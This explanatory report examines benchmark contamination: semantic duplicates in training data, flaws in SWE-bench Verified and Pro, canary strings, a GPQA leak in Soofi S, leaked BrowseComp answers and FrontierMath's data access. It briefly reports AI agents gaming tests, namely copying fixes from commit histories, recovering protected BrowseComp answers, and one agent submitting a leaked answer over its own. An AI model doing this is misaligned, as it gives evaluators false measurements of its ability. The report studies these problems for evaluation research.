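### Searching by meaning

An embedding search can find a question in different words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure for comparing two lists u and v is their cosine similarity,

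cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A high value often means only that two texts share a topic, so a person or another model still has to compare them.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, and all the post-training data of its Instruct version. For each test item, the researchers took the 100 most similar texts from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash compared each text with the item, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP. The string search in *Infini-gram mini* had classed at most 1.4% of MBPP as dirty. The two searches covered different corpora, but most of the gap probably comes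 from what each method counts as a match.

The study defines semantic duplicates broadly. A training text counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so more general problems and different problems with the same algorithm are included. Of the Codeforces pairs, 63% are different problems with an identical algorithm, and only about 27% restate the same task, sometimes in another language. For MBPP the shares are 43% and 30%. MBPP's problems are also so simple that a large collection of code is very likely to contain something similar. For example, one problem is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line attempt at the same function in another programming language.

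The search also counted tasks whether or not the data included correct answers. The instructions for MBPP told Gemini to ignore any solutions. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob play a game in which she tries to eat as many cakes as possible and he tries to stop her. The post-training data contain a reworded version with a program attached, but the program is wrong because it picks the best outcome for Alice on Bob's turns too.

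To check Gemini's judgments, the researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini recognized at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, so the researchers call their figures lower bounds.

False matches instead inflate the share of problems that appear to have duplicates. Gemini wrongly flagged 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts 99% of the time, so a finding of "at least one in 100" would be meaningless without the second check. The MBPP result holds anyway, because the single most similar text was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. For Codeforces, that figure is 28% and reaches 76% only when 100 texts are considered, so the result depends much more on Gemini's accuracy. Gemini wrongly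 flagged none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs, but the hand-labeled sample had only 23 of them.

Ordinary decontamination would have removed few of these duplicates. The Olmo team's method caught 5.8% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods the researchers tried, combined, caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Of the nine model releases the researchers surveyed, only the Gemini 2.5 release mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

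### Training on duplicates

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates to see how much its scores rose. They split each benchmark in half, trained on duplicates of one half, and tested on the original items of both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. One benchmark was MuSR, 250 murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines. Each semantic duplicate of a mystery told a new story from the same outline, and some versions also changed details that didn't affect the answer.

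| Training data | MuSR, half with duplicates | MuSR, other half | MBPP, half with duplicates | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0% (whole test) | | 46.4% (whole test) | |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 68.6% (whole test) | | 48.8% (whole test) | |

The largest gain, 22 points, was on the half of MuSR for which the model had seen no duplicates. The paper calls this shallow generalization, because the model improved on both halves of the benchmark but not on a related benchmark. The controls were testing on the half without duplicates, training on similar texts that weren't duplicates, and testing on a second benchmark of the same kind.

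Neither control is strong for MuSR. Olmo 3's data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, so even the most similar texts were poor practice for the test. The second benchmark, TrueDetective, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only 28%, where guessing would give about 24%. A better control would have been new mysteries from the same program that didn't duplicate any test item. Since the two halves improved equally, such mysteries might well have produced the same 22-point gain. In that case, the model learned how to solve this type of puzzle, and duplicating test items added nothing.

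On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the copied half and 2 on the other, which is clearer evidence of item-specific gains. Semantic duplicates added 9 and 7 points respectively, and raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. These gains look more like better programming than contamination. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes hurt, although the model had already trained on about half of that test.

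A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the MBPP matches sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were real duplicates, or 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained for ten passes on data with this proportion of MuSR duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data.

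The amount of duplication is realistic for MBPP, but MuSR had no natural duplicates. Ten passes is also far more than the two the Olmo team made at this stage. After five passes, the two Qwen models showed a benefit on the other half but Olmo 3 did not, and part of Olmo 3's later lead came from a fall in the clean model's score. The effect is real in this setting, but its size in an ordinary training run is uncertain.

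### What an empty search result proves

An exact search of an open corpus can prove that a particular string is absent, but it has to cover every training stage, as the ZebraLogic copies show. This rules out copies of the question in that wording, and so any answer paired with such a copy. It doesn't rule out the 1987 version, a translation, or a results file that contains only "7: 333". The search can even miss a copy that differs only in capitalization, because *Infini-gram mini* treats capital and lowercase letters as different characters.

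An embedding search can find more kinds of match, but it gives weaker evidence about each. A text with a single copy in the pretraining data has a 1% chance of being in a 1% sample. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in their pretraining sample, but the full data could still contain dozens of copies. They searched all of the post-training data, so finding no duplicates there is stronger evidence that it contains none.

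For a closed corpus, outsiders have to use the public web as a stand-in. Li and colleagues searched Bing for test items, limiting the search to the years when a model's developer was probably collecting data, and then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. They found 54 items from the commonsense test WinoGrande online, but only 14 of them in Common Crawl. Even a page in Common Crawl may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter out most of the crawl.

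*BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, skips that step and assumes that if a question is online, at least one model has probably trained on it. It found that web search, with language models judging the results, was more accurate than an exact search of open corpora. But it measured accuracy by whether a question was online, which favors web search.

A web search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. The search engine may not index the page, or the page may have disappeared after a developer copied it. Commercial developers also train on licensed data, synthetic data and users' conversations, none of which a web search covers.

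## SWE-bench Verified: public bug reports with fixes published elsewhere

Open-source software projects publish their bug reports and their fixes, usually on separate pages. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned 2,294 of these reports into test questions. A model receives a bug report from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to remove the bug. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released a selection of 500 of these tasks as SWE-bench Verified, with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and vague descriptions. It was the standard test of AI coding for the next 18 months.

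The prompt doesn't contain the fix, but the project's public history does.

### How a link pairs a report with its fix

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to bug report 18212, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The fix is on the page of a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept. The pull request's description contains the line "Fixes #18212".

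That line pairs the fix with the report, although a model has to use the number to connect the two pages. In the translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, pairs split across two documents still inflated scores, though less than pairs in one document. The SymPy pages should be easier to connect than those translations, because both pages also contain the unusual name `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's own public files store each report together with its fix, so a model trained on them wouldn't have to connect separate pages.

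### OpenAI's two reasons for dropping the benchmark

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for extra behavior. The SymPy task is one of these. Its pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but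 the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve from the description, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Faulty tests make leaked information more useful, though they aren't themselves evidence of contamination, because a model can remember an arbitrary function name that it couldn't work out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned that from Django's release notes without reading the bug report or the fix.

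To test for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the description, the fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added to the conversation. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI took replies that reproduced the published fix, or exact details of the description, as proof that a model had seen the task in training. It published one example for each model, and the examples are not equally convincing.

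The Gemini example is the strongest. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task's identifier, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the description and the fix. Gemini replied that Django's username check accepts a name that ends in a line break. It named the right file, changed `$` to `\Z` in the right two patterns, and gave the right line numbers. Nothing in the identifier suggests usernames, so Gemini must have learned to associate the two.

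GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the two lines that the real fix adds, which check for a missing username or password. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the function looks for the username under a different label, so they would reject users whose name arrives that way. A good programmer could also have guessed the two lines from the hint.

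Claude Opus 4.5 recited four lines of code and the comment above them from Astropy, an astronomy library. The real fix only deletes those lines, which a model taking the test can already read in the code it receives. The recitation shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall. The Decoder, a news site, suggests in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* that the company may have had a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But one of the published examples of recall is from OpenAI's own model, and other researchers have found similar recall. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

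### Estimating how much recall adds to the score

*BenchChecker* tries to identify contaminated tasks and recalculate scores without them. It first checks whether the model trained on the project, then whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. It doesn't compare the model's fix with the published one, because a model can reason its way to the same fix or write a memorized one differently.

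1. Find pieces of code that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere.
2. Use a small model to select cases where the preceding code doesn't give the word away.
3. Show the tested model the code up to that word, collect many continuations, and count a hit if any of them supplies the word.
4. Calculate how likely that many hits would be if the model had never seen the project.
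5. If the project seems to have been in the training data, take its last version before the cutoff and find where the fix belongs.
6. Compare the published fix with the code there, ignoring comments and formatting. If every part has a close match, mark the task as contaminated.
7. If the comparison is inconclusive, put the later code into the buggy version and run the benchmark's tests. If they pass, mark the task as contaminated.

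Step 4 uses the binomial distribution. If a model gets a hit in an unseen project with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n tries is

p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With P₀ = 0.1, a model would average two hits in 20 tries and get six or more only 1.1% of the time. *BenchChecker* also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

The method worked well on StarCoder2, an open model with public training data, flagging 97.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were in that data and 9% of the others. For closed models, steps 1 to 4 found that every model had trained on every project, so only steps 5 to 7 determined which tasks were flagged as contaminated. Those steps use nothing about the model except its cutoff date.

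The table shows the best submission for each model. The relative drop is the fall as a share of the original score.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks only | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 11.0 | 17.6% |
| o3 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 9.3 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 8.7% |

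*BenchChecker* interprets the shrinking relative drop as a sign that newer models generalize better. In percentage points, the change is much smaller, and Claude 3.5 lost more than GPT-4. The paper's headline result, a relative drop of more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, is based on very few tasks. One submission using Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of the 42 tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, and 6 of the 25 unflagged ones, a relative drop of 28%. If 7 of the 14 solved tasks had been unflagged instead of 6, the drop would have been 16%.

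It's also doubtful that the unflagged tasks are clean. A task usually escapes the flag because someone later rewrote or removed the fix. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so a model's training data could still include the original fix, from its pull request or an older copy of the project. Code that needed rewriting may also have been harder to fix, which would lower scores on these tasks regardless of contamination. *BenchChecker*'s three-month guess for unstated cutoffs matters little here, because a few months rarely change whether a fix from 2022 came before the cutoff.

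Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead changed the code given to the models. They renamed everything specific to a project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug report, reordered parts of the files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. With all four changes, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and three other models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most 2 points.

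The models therefore seem to rely more on knowing the project than on remembering the question. Some of that is real skill, since a programmer who knows Django also finds bugs in it faster, but it won't carry over to a company's private code.

As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. The control is too small to settle this. If the disguise had the same relative effect as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

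### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 longer tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Can the public read the tasks? | Can the public read the projects' code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 with copyleft licenses | Yes | Yes |
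| Held-out | 858 | 12 with copyleft licenses | No | Yes |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 bought from startups | No | No |

Scale keeps the held-out set's selection of tasks and rewritten descriptions secret, but the fixes are in public projects. Although a developer can't train on the benchmark's file, a model may still have been trained on the answers. Only the commercial set has fixes that were never public.

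Early models did worse on the commercial set. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, and GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of company code, though it could come from leaked fixes.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, in July 2026, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the public set. The reason this time was faulty tasks rather than contamination. An automated review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. In eight months, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes were the main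 problem in only about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. In the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, or the engineers may have been too strict.

The benchmark is still in use but has lost much of its standing. Scale Labs still advertises "Non-Contamination by Design", and LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *SWE-bench Pro*, lists a new result from the developer Ornith in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark before the audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the public test environments can still contain later versions of the code, so this test-time exposure can happen without web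 access.

### Whether a copyleft license keeps code out of training

The GPL and other copyleft licenses let anyone use, copy and change a program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must release it under the same license, with its source code. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data. The barrier exists only if a company fears a court would treat its model, or the model's output, as a changed version of the program. The license doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code, so the argument is a prediction about how cautious AI companies are.

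Deng and colleagues don't test that prediction, though they could have tried something like the first four steps of *BenchChecker* on their 11 public projects. A company that excludes copyleft projects from its code collection may still pick up their fixes from a general web crawl, through copies of the project or discussions of the bug.

Evidence suggests that the licenses didn't keep the code out. By February, OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites two later admissions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it noted that labs had seen "evidence of memorization" on the public set, and when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its checks had flagged some of the benchmark's problems.

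OpenAI also reported that no model could recite a complete SWE-bench Pro fix word for word. This is weak evidence for the license argument, because the fixes average 107 lines, and even a model that has memorized a text that long will rarely recite it without an error. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines.

A copyleft license is therefore a reason to ask whether a developer excluded the code, but not evidence that the developer did. A developer's statement that it filters out copyleft code would be better evidence, especially if the statement covered web pages as well as code collections.

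Some newer benchmarks avoid the question by using tasks written for the benchmark. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks whose solutions were never added to the projects. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results on DeepSWE instead of either version of SWE-bench. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 tasks written by engineers who know the code well, and 76 of them are private.

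## GPQA, BrowseComp and FrontierMath: answer keys that are marked, encrypted or withheld

The fixes in SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. GPQA, BrowseComp and FrontierMath use newly written questions, so their creators could choose how to protect the answers. GPQA publishes its answers with a marker that developers can use to filter them out of training data. OpenAI encrypted BrowseComp's questions and answers. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, kept nearly all of the benchmark's problems private.

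### How a canary string works

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions from 2023. According to the *GPQA* dataset card, experts from other fields got only 34% of the questions right, even though they spent more than half an hour on them. Random guessing would get 25%. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. GPQA's creators put a canary string in the files and asked users not to post the questions online in plain text.

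A canary string is usually a long random identifier, often placed next to a sentence saying that the file should never appear in training data. A developer can search its data for the identifier and drop every document that contains it. The search is exact, takes little compute, and doesn't require a copy of the test.

Outsiders can use the same string to check a finished model by giving it the first half of the identifier and seeing whether it produces the rest. If the identifier has 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing the last 16 is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A model that gets them right has almost certainly trained on a text containing the string. That text could be a blog post about canary strings, though, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model saw the questions.

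A canary string protects only the document it is in. Suppose the organizers of the school contest put one at the bottom of their results file. The teacher who explains problem 7 on a forum copies the question but has no reason to copy the string, so the forum thread passes the filter. A reworded or translated version passes it too. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still have learned the questions from unmarked copies.

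Developers also have to apply the filter, and apply it to the right data. OpenAI says in its GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench, the benchmark that made canary strings popular, accidentally ended up in the model's training data.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a model with unusually thorough public documentation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source in the model's 27 trillion tokens of training data. The team added one of these sources, QA-base, in a later stage of training similar to Olmo 3's midtraining. QA-base was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German.

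QA-base is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Shortly after the release, outsiders browsing the dataset there found that it also contained paraphrased GPQA questions, including some from GPQA Diamond, and German machine translations of them. The team checked its records and confirmed this.

GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face names a dataset's only part "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected data by that name, so it took the whole test. A canary string does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because such a program normally passes only the question, the options and the answer to the model that rewrites them, so the string is dropped at the first step.

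Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during that stage, or by about 22 questions. The team tracked its scores throughout and noticed nothing, because the rise was gradual and other scores rose too. Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points, and its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of paraphrased test data slowly inflates scores in a way that looks just like learning.

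Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, gives a better idea of the leak's effect. The original text of The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. On similar tests without a known leak, the two models are nearly level. Soofi S leads by 1.1 points on the science part of MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and trails by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. Most of the GPQA lead may therefore have come from the leaked questions. This is a rough estimate, because with only 198 questions the standard error of the gap is about 5 points.

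In the formula for paired answers, c = 1 because all the GPQA answers leaked. If the model's true accuracy was 34%, it would reach 43% by recalling only one in seven of the answers it would otherwise have missed.

The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and released a corrected QA-base. The other rankings didn't change. The team also found the same mistake with three benchmarks it hadn't used for testing: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Droste and colleagues write that checking the label "was our responsibility".

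In an update to The Decoder's article, Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS argues that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public. That seems right. The problem was not visible in the scores, so the same mistake in a closed model would probably have gone unnoticed.

The consortium's other points are weaker. It says the affected data are a tiny part of the corpus, but 448 questions are a tiny part of any corpus, and in the training experiments the gain depended on how often a model had seen each item. It also says a test on private data confirmed its results, but Ellamind, the company that ran the test, belongs to the consortium.

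To prevent a repeat, the team now keeps a list of approved parts for each dataset, which addresses the cause. It also checks its final training data for n-grams from its tests. That check probably wouldn't have caught these questions, since a similar search of Olmo 3's data missed nearly all the semantic duplicates, and a German translation shares even fewer words with an English question.

### BrowseComp and answers found during the test

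BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an AI agent can find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Because the published file is encrypted, a crawler that copies it collects unreadable text, while researchers can still decrypt it to run the test. (The mathematicians behind First Proof encrypted their solutions for a different reason, to keep them secret until a fixed release date.)

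Encrypting an answer key does not stop people who have read it from publishing the answers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that BrowseComp answers had leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation*, 2026). A researcher who prints one question and its answer as an example publishes that pair in plain text.

When Anthropic reviewed its own results, it flagged 11 problems from its best run with Claude Opus 4.6. Nine were ordinary leaks, in which the model came across the answer on a page while searching. In the other two, the model recovered protected answers itself.

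The table gives the corrections from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single-agent rows count only the cases that Anthropic's original check missed.

| Model and setup | Problems flagged | Still correct without the leaks | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked wrong without a rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
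| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked wrong without a rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |

Every correction is smaller than one point. The leaks seem to matter more on hard questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 82% overall, so it would be expected to solve about nine of 11 typical problems without help, but it solved only five. This may be because a model searches longer when a question is hard, and so opens more pages that might contain the answer.

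For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and tried the flagged problems again. This stops the model from reading the answers on those pages during the test, but it may already have learned an answer in training if, for example, a blog post containing it was online before the training cutoff. Opus 4.6 could in principle have recalled the answers to some of the eight problems it solved again, although it may equally have found them by legitimate searching.

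Other tests can help separate the two kinds of exposure. If the leaking page is newer than the model's training data, the model can only have seen it during the test. If the model answers correctly without web access, the answer must have come from training, reasoning or a guess. On BrowseComp, a correct answer without any searching is suspicious because the authors chose facts that are hard to find.

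### How often search agents find the answer key

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) measured test-time exposure on three benchmarks that were not designed for search. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). They recorded every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of it on Hugging Face.

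The agents found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and during between 1.9% and 4.2% of their attempts at GPQA. So by mid-2025 people had reposted GPQA questions despite being asked not to. Anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an unrestricted copy, and Han and colleagues found that other users had done so. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, noticed that the uploaded copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer.

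On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another was over 20 points more accurate. To check whether the contaminated questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point.

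Han and colleagues argue that a 3% contamination rate can change the ranking of models with close scores, such as o3 and o4-mini, which are 2.2 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam. That rate would move a score by 3 points only if every leaked answer turned a wrong response into a right one. If the effect were half a point, o3 would still lead. But Hugging Face isn't the only site with copies. Blocking it removed only a small part of what the agents gained from searching, and Han and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining gain comes from papers, blogs and mirror sites.

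They also limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for the agent with the longest searches. Some of the newer pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions, while others may have been ordinary recent sources, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Perplexity's date filter also relies on information that some pages lack.

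GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions, even with no search. The agents apparently didn't need to look anything up for most of the questions they answered correctly.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the contamination rate depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark. Measuring that rate requires a full record of what the agent did. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a later study with six medical benchmarks, used Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research for its main experiments, partly because that agent's search queries, visited pages and intermediate summaries are visible.

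### FrontierMath: private problems that OpenAI could read

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written several hundred new problems for it, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI published only a few samples. At first, no model solved more than 2% of the problems, but on December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

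That same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned the support, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

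Epoch AI then added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI was also preparing a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company hadn't trained on FrontierMath or on any data inspired by it, and that it had downloaded the problems only long after it had fixed o3's training data. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

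FrontierMath's problems were not on the web, so a web crawl couldn't have collected them, but OpenAI had both the problems and the answers. Until December 2024, someone who read that the benchmark was private could easily have concluded that no developer had the answers. From then on, the claim that o3 hadn't seen them rested on OpenAI's word about its own conduct, though no evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. The benchmark gave much stronger protection for models from companies without access.

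In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's higher one from December isn't good evidence of contamination. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better setup, and that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

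A held-out set allows a more direct check, because a model trained on the other solutions should do worse on the held-out problems. If 50 of 300 problems are held out and accuracy is about 25%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1875/250 + 0.1875/50) = 0.067, or about 7 points. The gap would have to reach 13 points to be statistically significant, so the check can detect large-scale memorization but not a modest leak. It also assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the others.

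With question-only access to the 50 problems, OpenAI could still produce its own answers, for example by majority vote. This would have been little use when models solved 2% of the problems, but it becomes more useful as they improve. Any private benchmark faces a milder version of this problem when an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's service, because the questions pass through the developer's computers.

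Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that a private test run by a trusted third party prevents leaks but makes the results harder for others to verify. They propose publishing the answers in plain text and the questions in a form that models can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it stores a set of numbers that it then uses to write its response. The benchmark's creators would publish those numbers, made with one or more reference models, instead of the question. Anyone testing a different model would first have to convert the numbers into a form that model can use.

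This proposal reverses the usual arrangement of public questions and hidden answers, and an answer is of little use in training without its question. But it only works if nobody can recover the question, which is doubtful. A model that can answer the question from the stored numbers might also be able to repeat it, and the developer could then train on that text.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

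If leaks are a major reason why benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this on 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Their index compares the highest score, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅:

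R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. S is close to 1 if the five scores are nearly equal, and close to 0 if they are far apart. A standard error would normally have n in the denominators, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of 0.7 or above). The study found no meaningful difference in S between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones. It advises benchmark authors not to rely on a private test set alone.

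That advice is sensible, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. About 48% of all the benchmarks were saturated. If keeping a test private halved this rate to 24%, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and privacy would appear to make no difference. Akhtar and colleagues write that their result rejects the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster. It would be more accurate to say they found no support for it. The data are also a single snapshot, so they show how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how fast it became saturated.

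The choice of √n matters too. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Replacing √n with n lowers S to 0.05, which counts as low. When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

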